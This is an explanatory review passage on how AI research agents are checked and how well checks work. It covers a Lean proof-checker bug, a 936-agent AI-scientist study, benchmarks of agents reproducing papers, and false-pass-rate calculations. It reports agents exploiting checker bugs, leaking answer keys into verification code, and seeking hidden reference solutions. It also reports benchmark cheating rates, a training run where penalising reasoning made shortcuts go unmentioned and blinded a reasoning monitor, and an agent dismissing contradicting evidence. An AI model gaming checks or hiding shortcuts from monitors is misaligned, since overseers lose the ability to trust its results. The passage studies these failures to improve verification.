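The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it had a serious bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no "sorry", but it was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

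According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The tool that compares a proof's final statement with a reference could not prevent this. The independent checker that later accepted the Fermat proof did not have this bug, though it had recently had a different one.

Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to trigger a bug that makes a proof checker accept a false proof, because doing so requires an unusual construction. The danger is greater when a model searches for anything the checker will accept, because finding a bug may be easier than finding a proof. Running a second, independently written checker makes such a bug much harder to exploit, since the same false proof then has to pass both.

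### Running the code behind a paper

Most scientific claims have no formal statement to prove, so research agents rely more on running programs. The largest study of this is *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

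People set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so anyone could repeat them by running the code.

The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported figures to the files that contained them. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But figures copied accurately from a program's output can still be wrong if the program has errors.

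In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal. Its referees, also models, read only the text of each submission and wrote 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. The researchers tested such referees on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of the same drafts. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. An agent that revised until the referees had no objections would have kept rewriting most of the corrected drafts.

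When the referees ran out of computing credit, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

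After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant. All of these papers could report their programs' output accurately and still be wrong. The editor found the faults by reading the code before anyone ran it, so part of the benefit came from checking more than the paper's text.

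Running the code can then settle whether a criticism matters. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Major criticisms were therefore more likely than minor ones to overturn the conclusion, but did so only about half the time. An agent that accepted every major criticism without testing it would have abandoned many conclusions that held up.

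*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests the same idea on studies of how language models work internally. It too finds that running the code exposes failures that reading the paper does not, such as missing files that are needed to reproduce the key results.

### When the numbers are right and the conclusion is wrong

The 936 agents did worst at interpreting their programs' output, which rerunning a program does not check. In 68 percent of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect.

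Suppose a new method answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and the old one answers 60 of another 100. The difference is not significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 18 points better, so the data are consistent with the new method being useless or very good. Rerunning the experiment's code will give 65 and 60 again, but it won't reveal the mistake of concluding from those numbers that the new method is no better.

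The agents also misread equipment failures. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on how often they could call a model, and presented the plot as evidence of a "collapse" of self-improvement. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* quotes the paper's conclusion that interaction among agents "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour". However, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers and 202 similar human preprints without knowing who wrote them, and scored the agents' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale for rigour and for matching claims to evidence. But the models saw only text, and the study had found text-only judges unreliable because all 21 configurations it tested failed a simple check that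 used text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The agents were better at testing ideas than at coming up with them. Running code can expose a false claim, but it gives little help in choosing a worthwhile question. In continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, 90 percent of 166 human conference papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20 percent of the agents' 125 core studies.

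Checking also helps only if the agent does it. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a research agent guided only by a prompt claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the eight held up when verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed when the researchers built in checks that the agent could not skip.

### How much the feedback has to say

A failed test can return anything from a bare error message to a full explanation. In *RECODE-H*, Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the amount of detail matters, using 102 programming tasks from published research papers, mostly in machine learning. For each task, a model had to write a missing part of the paper's code and could revise it over up to ten rounds of feedback. Unit tests ran the model's code and the original side by side and compared the results.

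The feedback had five levels, each adding to the one before:

- Level 0 reports that the code failed and provides the log.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the error.
- Level 2 explains why the error occurred.
- Level 3 describes in words how to fix it.
- Level 4 supplies the correct code.

GPT-5 solved 29.4 percent of the tasks without feedback and 71.6 percent with the most detailed feedback. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 10.8 to 70.6 percent. Even minimal diagnostic feedback nearly doubled the share of tests passed.

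A language model wrote this feedback with the original code in view, although the paper calls it human feedback. The upper levels are therefore close to an oracle label, and level 4 gives the answer. The gain from minimal diagnosis is the more realistic result, though even there the reviewer knew what the code should look like. GPT-5 still failed more than a quarter of the tasks when it had the correct code and only needed to fit it into the rest of the program.

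Most failures came from misreading the paper or not knowing enough about the field, and few came from syntax errors. Error messages are good at exposing syntax errors, but they are much less useful when a model has implemented the wrong method in code that runs without errors.

### Programs that run and give the wrong physics

PRBench, a benchmark from Peking University, tests agents without a helpful reviewer. An agent reads a physics paper that relies on computer simulation and has to reproduce its numerical results. In spring 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, scored 34 percent overall. The score combined understanding of the paper, correctness of the code and accuracy of the results. No agent reproduced all the results of any paper within the required accuracy.

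The agents did well on questions about the papers' methods, so reading was not the main problem. They made small mistakes in turning formulas into code, such as wrong signs, and sometimes solved an easier problem than the one in the paper. One task called for a model of the nucleus in which the forces on each particle depend on all the others, but the agent solved the equation for a single particle in a fixed field. In another task, the agent gave a symbol its meaning in modern software, although the older paper used it for a different quantity.

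None of these mistakes makes a program crash. The agents tended to take a run without error messages as a sign that the result was correct, and seldom tested special cases where they could have predicted the answer. Some noticed that a result was wrong but failed to fix the cause, which is a separate weakness.

The score comes from a model that is now several generations old, and the agents had fairly basic instructions. So it is better evidence of where this kind of work goes wrong than of what an agent could do at the end of 2026.

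### Waiting for the laboratory

An experiment tests an equation against the world, but an agent gets far fewer chances to learn from experiments than from Lean or a simulation. In their review of biomedical discovery, Fang, Li, Zitnik and colleagues expect agents to need plans that span days to months. Axiom's agents formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. If one test takes two weeks, an agent would get only one result in that time.

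Noisy experiments can lead a model to abandon correct hypotheses. Suppose an experiment gives the wrong result one time in five, and a model abandons any hypothesis that the result contradicts. The model will then abandon 20 percent of its correct hypotheses, which matches the highest harm rate in Zhang's full counts. Running the experiment five times and following the majority result would lower the figure to about 6 percent if the errors are independent, but would take five times the resources. It would not remove an error that affects every run in the same way, such as one caused by a contaminated sample.

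An experimental result is also only partly informative, because the experiment tests the hypothesis together with the equipment and conditions. In Lima and Arun's pendulum experiment, air resistance distorted the earlier measurements, and a model that received only those might have revised a correct formula to fit them. To make the right correction, it would have had to identify the bob, rather than the formula, as the likely problem and propose another experiment with a heavier one.

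For these reasons, well-documented cases of a model testing a hypothesis by experiment and then revising it are still rare. Zitnik and colleagues describe the evidence for this loop as often anecdotal, although several systems have made findings that laboratories later confirmed.

One of the clearer cases is Robin, a system that looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb et al., 2025). Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. Researchers tested a first set on cultured cells and gave Robin the data. A drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK helped the cells clear debris. Robin then proposed a study of gene activity, which pointed to a pump that removes fats from cells. It also used the results so far to suggest a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil,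 a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma.

The experiments changed what Robin proposed next. But people did the laboratory work, and an effect in cultured cells does not show that a treatment would work in patients. The first results supported Robin's general idea and helped narrow it, so we don't know whether Robin would have dropped the idea if the cells had not responded.

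## What models do with evidence that contradicts them

A model that receives a clear negative result can overlook it, explain it away, or note it and carry on as before. In each of these cases, even perfectly reliable feedback does not improve accuracy.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how research agents handle evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In four domains, the agent mainly had to carry out a largely known procedure: simulating molecules, placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, training a program to predict a material's properties, or operating a real atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network. In the eighth, it planned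 how to make a molecule from commercially available chemicals.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two wrappers. A wrapper, or scaffold, is the program that gives a model its instructions, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results. One wrapper, ReAct, has the model write out its thoughts before each action. The other lets the model request tools through a built-in format without explaining why.

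Claude did best in most domains. It placed a molecule on a surface successfully every time, but in the ReAct wrapper it identified the ions in only 60 percent of the easiest solutions and 28 percent of the hardest. GPT-4o identified them in 6 percent of the easiest and none of the hardest.

### Turning a record of the work into a graph

The complete record of a run is called a trace. To study the traces, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about the evidence, or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, Claude drew arrows between the steps. An arrow could show that a test produced evidence, that a judgment contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaced another. Each label and arrow needed a supporting quotation from the trace.

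In one trace, an agent running on Claude tried to identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance. In this technique, hydrogen atoms produce signals whose size reflects the number of atoms.

1. **Hypothesis:** The agent proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group, in which one carbon atom carries two identical CH₃ groups.
2. **Test:** It simulated the spectrum of that molecule.
3. **Evidence:** The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from three.
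4. **Judgment:** The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", because the measurement pointed to a single CH₃ group.
5. **Commitment:** In its final answer, the agent put the mismatch down to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

The graph has an arrow from the judgment to the hypothesis it contradicts, but no arrow to a replacement. The agent's excuse was also bad, because two CH₃ groups contain six hydrogens however inaccurate the simulation is. The agent even listed as support a signal split into four peaks, which fits one neighbouring CH₃ group, whereas an isopropyl group would split it into seven.

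### How often agents used their evidence

The researchers searched the graphs for patterns like this one. Evidence counts as ignored if the agent never uses it afterwards, and a belief counts as updated only if a revised hypothesis replaces an earlier one.

| Pattern in the trace | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
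| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

These percentages come from 619 labelled traces, far fewer than the 25,000 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*. All the labelled traces came from runs that used the ReAct wrapper, because it makes the model write down its reasoning.

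The 68 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a single unused result is enough to put a trace in this group, and an average run contained between 15 and 39 messages from the agent, depending on the domain. The labelling rules also counted every tool reply as evidence, which would include a confirmation that a file had been saved. This may be why the rate was higher in the domains with a known procedure (82 percent) than in those with something to discover (60 percent). Claude, the most successful model, had the highest rate, but it also used its tools more than the others and so had more results to leave unused.

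Science News reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 percent of the time. That is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents revise when evidence contradicts them.

A fairer comparison is between revisions and contradictions that the agent left unresolved. Claude revised a belief after a refutation in 41 percent of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 percent. For GPT-4o the figures were 21 and 24 percent. Some traces may contain both, so these numbers don't give an exact rate, but Claude seems to have responded to contradictions more often than it left them unresolved. A passage in the paper's appendix gives much lower revision rates, 4 percent for Claude and 1 percent for GPT-4o, but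 only the higher figures fit the paper's main results.

### What the labels can miss

Three experts who checked the labels on 25 traces agreed with Claude 95.7 percent of the time and with one another 92.6 percent of the time. This is good support for the labels and arrows Claude supplied, but ignored evidence shows up as a missing arrow, and the checks seem to have covered mainly the labels and arrows that were present.

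Claude could have left arrows out for several reasons, which would make the published rate of ignored evidence too high. It was told to omit any arrow it was unsure of and to draw only those with explicit support in the text. It also read 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. And an agent may take evidence into account without writing that it did, as models often did with the planted errors in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

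Outside scientists disagree about how much written reasoning can show. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science News that the study goes beyond ordinary benchmarks, which measure only results. The same article describes work by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and others, in which models wrote correct intermediate steps and then gave a wrong answer, or the reverse. Kambhampati takes this as evidence that models don't truly reason. This mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about the graphs, which are built from the same kind of text.

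### The model and the wrapper

To find out what success depended on, Ríos-García and colleagues used quizzes in each domain to estimate the models' knowledge and reasoning ability. They fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task, the wrapper and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, the domain and its level of difficulty for 30.1 percent, and the wrapper for 1.5 percent.

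The researchers conclude that better wrappers alone can't repair the agents' reasoning and that developers will have to train models to reason differently. Their result doesn't support quite so broad a claim. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the experiment varies it, and they tested three models of very different ability but only two wrappers, both simple. Neither wrapper had a separate planner, a second agent to criticise the first, or a rule requiring the agent to resolve contradictions before answering.

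Some effects of the wrapper were very large despite the small average. Switching GPT-OSS-120B from the ReAct wrapper to the other one raised its success rate from 0 to 100 percent at placing a molecule on a surface, and from 5 to 78 percent on the easiest synthesis problems. The likely cause is formatting, since 41 percent of its traces contained malformed responses. Claude, by contrast, did better with ReAct on spectra. The statistical model assigns each wrapper one average effect for all three models, so differences like these partly cancel out.

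A wrapper that imposes a stricter procedure may still need a capable model to follow it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a wrapper that has agents record each hypothesis and attach evidence to it. More capable models reached a verdict on their hypotheses, while weaker ones left some unresolved. In one run, an agent proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations, and abandoned all three without attaching any results. Each model had only three runs, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

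### Starting an agent partway through

A second experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues doesn't depend on labels. They chose tasks on which agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and started new runs from part of an earlier run. The new agent received either the first one or two steps, or everything except the last one or two. The software repeated the earlier tool calls so the state of the experiment matched the record, and the agent continued as if the work were its own. The researchers ran 15 trials under each condition.

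When the task was to train a program to predict material properties, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. When the task was to identify molecules or ions, or to plan a synthesis, success rose only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run, with most of the work already done. Ríos-García and colleagues write that the faulty reasoning patterns persist even with this much help, but the results they report for the experiment are success rates, which went up.

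When agents inherited nearly all of a failed attempt to identify a molecule or a set of ions, they succeeded at most 12 percent of the time, compared with at least 40 percent on the machine-learning task. The agents could run more tests and change their minds, but they seldom recovered from reasoning that had already gone wrong. The drop in the ion experiments may be partly due to the repeated steps, which would have used up some of a limited sample.

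### When the model already has the right answer

The most direct way to contradict a model is to show it the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) questions in arithmetic and logic. When a model got one wrong, they showed it its reasoning and the correct answer, then asked it to write a hint that would have helped, without including the answer. The model then tried the question again with only the hint to help it.

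Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. For a model that started at 70 percent, that would mean correcting about 15 percent of its wrong answers. The improvement is small, and the conditions were favourable. As with other uses of oracle labels, the procedure could not make right answers wrong, and some of the gain may come simply from having a second try. Models trained to reason at length gained no more than the others.

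Many of the hints were too general to be useful or contradicted themselves. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and often included repetition or invented continuations of the problem. Long hints were still mostly unhelpful when Igitkhanian and Arakelyan compared 100 examples of similar difficulty, so hard questions alone are less likely to explain the pattern.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its flaw when it knows the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. This is reasonable, but the experiment also requires the model to describe the flaw without giving the answer away, and then to use its own description. A model could correctly identify the flaw and still fail at either of those steps. They limit their conclusion to small models, and research agents usually run on much larger ones.

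### Newer models

The three models in the main study were much weaker than the best available by late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the study's trace analysis on newer ones. The strongest of the three revised its beliefs most often, so newer models may well do better. Other experiments test parts of the same ability.

It helps to be clear about what a good response to a contrary result looks like. Take the earlier example of an experiment that gives the wrong result one time in five, and suppose the hypothesis has a 90 percent chance of being right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the hypothesis is right after one contrary result:

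(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

A second, independent contrary result lowers it to 36 percent. A sensible researcher would repeat the experiment after the first result and start looking for alternatives after the second.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models can update probabilities correctly over a series of experiments. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the model how likely each result was for each class. The model had to choose experiments and update its probabilities after every result. With reasoning off, every model's final probability for the correct class was at least 30 points lower than that of an ideal calculation. With reasoning on, newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal calculation did.

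In a harder version, the probabilities could only be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These models had exact information about how much each result should count, which researchers rarely have. Filbry and colleagues also tested models in a guessing game where the models had to judge how well each answer fitted each possibility. Reasoning helped here too, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a more basic success on scientific hypotheses, such as whether a drug increases a gene's activity. On average, every model became more confident after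 supporting evidence and less confident after contrary evidence, though one overreacted in both directions.

Before a model can respond to contrary evidence, it has to look for some. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tests this with games in which 12 models had to discover a hidden rule. A player whose guess is too narrow can keep confirming it with examples that fit, but learns more from trying one that should fail if the guess is right. Reasoning models generally did better at this than other models, but none came close to the best possible play. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents had up to 16 rounds of experiments to find the law governing a simulated world. GPT-5.5 found it in 35 of 55 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 25.

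*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes long tasks in which researchers introduced misleading information or reasoning into the work of agents running on eight models. The agents often continued without noticing, and an error that survived the step where it began was more likely to persist than to be corrected. Agents that did better on undisturbed tasks were not reliably harder to mislead. Agents can also defend general claims that their own data contradict, as *Position* reports from a particle-physics simulation.

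Open-ended research gives an agent more ways to avoid revising its conclusions. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026) describes a study by the CRUX project, which gave agents six days to investigate questions from two unpublished papers. When the agents received negative feedback, they tended to add caveats to their earlier findings instead of rethinking the study. When one agent found that a few signals inside a model were useless for its purpose, it overgeneralized and concluded that no internal signal could work.

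Some of the 936 AI scientists retracted claims without a person telling them to. Times Higher Education quotes one that withdrew its headline result and wrote that the correction should not "sit unshared". One of their hubs reported negative findings as often as positive ones. These agents worked with others, whereas those in the main study worked alone, under instructions that did not require them to account for evidence against their answers.

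## How much a passed check shows

The chance that a result is right after it passes a check depends on how likely it was to be right beforehand, how often the check passes right results, and how often it passes wrong ones (the false pass rate).

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose a model produces 100 right results and 100 wrong ones, and a check passes 95 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Then 115 results pass, of which 95, or 83 percent, are right.

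Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of right results / pass rate of wrong results)

The odds start at 1 to 1, and the fraction is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so the odds after passing are 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. The fraction measures the strength of the check. If right and wrong results pass equally often, the fraction equals 1 and a pass is no evidence that the result is right.

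Cutting the false pass rate from 20 to 5 percent would raise the chance that a passed result is right from 83 to 95 percent. Passing every right result instead of 95 percent of them would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

The starting probability matters just as much. If only one result in ten is right before the check, the same pass raises the probability that a result is right to just 35 percent. An agent that tests many speculative ideas is in this position, so most of the results that pass its check will be wrong.

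### Revising until the check passes

Now suppose the model may revise after each failure, up to five times in all. It is defending a claim that is either true or false, and each try is a new analysis of the same claim. If the claim is false, each analysis still passes with a probability of 20 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the false pass rate of the whole procedure is 67 percent. A true claim is almost certain to pass within five tries. Starting from even odds, the chance that a claim that passed is true is

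1 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.60

The check is the same as before, but a pass now raises the probability from 50 to only 60 percent.

A reader who knows the number of tries can better judge whether a claim is true. In this example, a claim that passes on the first try has an 83 percent chance of being true, but one that passes on the second has only a 23 percent chance, because true claims rarely fail this check and a failure is therefore strong evidence against a claim. In practice, a failure is weaker evidence because a bug can make the analysis of a true claim fail. Even so, a report that leaves out failed tries makes a pass look like stronger evidence than it is.

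The calculation also assumes that revision can't make a wrong result right. That suits a fixed claim, but when a model writes a program, each attempt has its own chance of being correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer in that case:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here N is the number of independent attempts, a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. If several attempts pass, one is chosen at random. With the numbers above and attempts that are right half the time, the chance of success rises from 47.5 percent with one attempt to 81.5 percent with five. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but the chance that a passing answer is right stays at a/s, or 83 percent, so the chance of success can never exceed that.

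Extra attempts are therefore harmless if every problem is equally hard, but they do damage when the model cannot solve some of the problems, because every pass on those is false. Real sets of problems usually vary in difficulty. Iyengar finds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems in 27 percent of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already described the consequence for code, where models solve easy tasks within a few attempts and false passes are more likely on the hard ones that remain. If accepting faulty code is harmful, further attempts soon do more harm than good.

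Real revisions are not independent either. A model that repeats the same mistake gains little from extra tries, and its false pass rate may stay near 20 percent. A model that reads why it failed may fix the error, or it may change only what the check examines, in which case the false pass rate can rise above 67 percent.

Agents sometimes go around a check altogether. In preliminary runs for *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), agents writing engineering programs tried to find the reference solutions outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated the agents. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how often newer models cheat in a benchmark of 25 scenarios by the safety company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated at a rate of 4.1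 percent, and models from several other companies cheated at rates of 10 percent or more. Even at 0.8 percent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have a 55 percent chance of doing so at least once.

### Training a model against a check

In training, a model can attempt a check many thousands of times rather than a handful, and it is rewarded whenever it passes. As an example, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

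Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. Such a monitor can catch only the shortcuts that the model mentions, so its false pass rate would have more than tripled even if it caught all of those.

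The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. But Google compared it with a similar run without access to the model's reasoning, where the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Adding more checks

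Several weak checks can together give strong evidence. Suppose three checks are each as good as the one above and err independently. If a result was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, passing all three raises the odds that it is right to 4.75³, or about 107 to 1, which is a probability of 99 percent. However, 14 percent of right results fail at least one of the three.

Independence here means that a wrong result that passes one check is no more likely than other wrong results to pass the next. Some checks meet this condition exactly. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two large matrices, A and B. Freivalds' algorithm picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) gives a probability of at most 1/2 that a wrong product passes one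 test, and at most (1/2)ᵏ that it passes k tests. For 20 tests, that is less than one in a million. The probabilities multiply because each test uses new random numbers that have nothing to do with the error.

Most checks on scientific work have no such guarantee. Suppose three checks each pass 20 percent of wrong results, but half of the wrong results that pass each check contain an error that none of the checks can detect. At least 10 percent of wrong results will then pass, however many such checks are used. A result that passes all three has an 89 percent probability of being right, instead of 99 percent. If the checks all miss exactly the same errors, the probability is 81 percent, slightly lower than after one check, because a right result could also have failed any of the three.

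Such overlap is common among the judge models in Iyengar's data. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote among judges makes accepted answers less reliable when it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. For example, suppose one judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, while a majority of five accepts 88 and 36 percent. If half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 73 to 71 percent. In Iyengar's data, voting increased the acceptance of wrong answers by the larger factor on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

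Checks of different kinds are more likely to miss different errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a system that combines fixed programs with a model that audits another model's work. One program checked whether every number in a report could be traced to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 wrong results that matched across the report, results file and run log. The auditing model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

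Dong also planted faults in 140 data items. A program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of them, the auditing model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. If the two checks had missed faults independently, they would have flagged about 114. Their misses were therefore close to independent, at least for the faults Dong planted.

### When the author writes the tests

Someone who misunderstands a task will probably build the same misunderstanding into the tests they write for it. With the pendulum, for example, a program and its test could both be based on the assumption of a small swing and give the same wrong answer of 0.502 seconds. The same problem arises when an agent checks its work for completeness against an incomplete plan.

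Hamdi and colleagues measured how well agents check their own scientific code. The 17 tasks involved finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure behaves by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models worked in two software environments, where they could run code, write tests and revise before submitting. The researchers then compared the outputs of the submitted programs with those of reference programs.

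In the simpler environment, 146 of the 501 submitted programs (29 percent) were wrong. In the other, 103 of 425 (24 percent) were wrong. These figures are the share of submitted programs that were wrong, not the false pass rate. The simpler environment also allows an estimate of how often the agents' own checks stopped bad work. Of the 155 runs there that did not produce a correct program, 146 ended with a submission anyway, and the other nine ran out of time or computing budget. Agents in that environment could only run code or submit, so they had no formal way to report failure.

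Three judge models read the records of the 249 wrong submissions and classified the faults in the checking. A submission could have several faults. In 73.1 percent, the tests covered too few cases. In 70.3 percent, the agent relied on general consistency checks, which many wrong programs also pass. In 28.5 percent, the tests contained the same error as the program. The judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, and another model decided the rest, so the percentages are approximate.

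Writing good tests is also a separate skill from writing good code. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1 percent of single attempts, the highest rate of any model. But only 49.9 percent of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct programs slightly less often, at 82.4 percent, but 82.6 percent of its tests did both.

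Hamdi and colleagues then had one model write the program and another write tests from the task description, without seeing the source code. The second model also decided when the program was good enough to submit. In the better arrangement, the chance that three attempts would all be right was 88.8 percent, while no agent that tested its own code exceeded 78.8 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the jobs, because the models differed too.

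### Measured false pass rates

To measure a false pass rate, researchers need to check work they know is wrong and count how much of it passes. Dong collected 110 short programs by a small Claude model that passed the tests supplied with the task but failed a stricter hidden set. An OpenAI model then audited each program eight times. It raised no serious objection to 89 percent of the programs in a single audit, and none to 70 percent across all eight.

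Dong repeated the test with scientific code, using steps from research problems in SciCode, a benchmark with numerical tests written by scientists. This time the auditors saw only the code and a description of the step, without any tests. One auditor was again an OpenAI model, and the other was the Claude model that had written the code. The last column below was calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the measured rates.

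| Check, with eight readings | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is right, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, general code | 84% | 70% | 55% |
| OpenAI model, scientific code | 64% | 27% | 70% |
| Code's own author, scientific code | 82% | 74% | 53% |

All three are weaker than the example at the start of this section. When the model that wrote the scientific code also checked it, a pass was almost no evidence that the code was correct.

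A lack of independence probably explains only part of that result, because the two auditors also differ in ability and in how readily they object. On the general code, Dong tried a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs. This auditor raised serious objections to almost none of the programs, right or wrong. When Dong counted minor objections too, it flagged 59 percent of the wrong programs, compared with only 35 percent for the OpenAI model, but it also flagged more of the right ones. It had reported many of the faults but rated them too minor to block the program.

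Some programs counted as wrong may be right. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) examined SciCode's problems one by one and corrected 262 defects. In 192 cases, the original version of the problem would have failed a correct solution, often because the reference answer contained a scientific mistake such as a wrong sign. Only eight tests were too lenient. For the general code, Dong's first three auditing models all missed the same 57 programs. Two models judged that the task description did not make the required behaviour clear for 44 of them.

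When a check is too strict, researchers can easily blame the model by mistake. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in a set of automatic tests, 24 of which caused the tests to reject correct work. In all but one case, the researchers first assumed the model was at fault.

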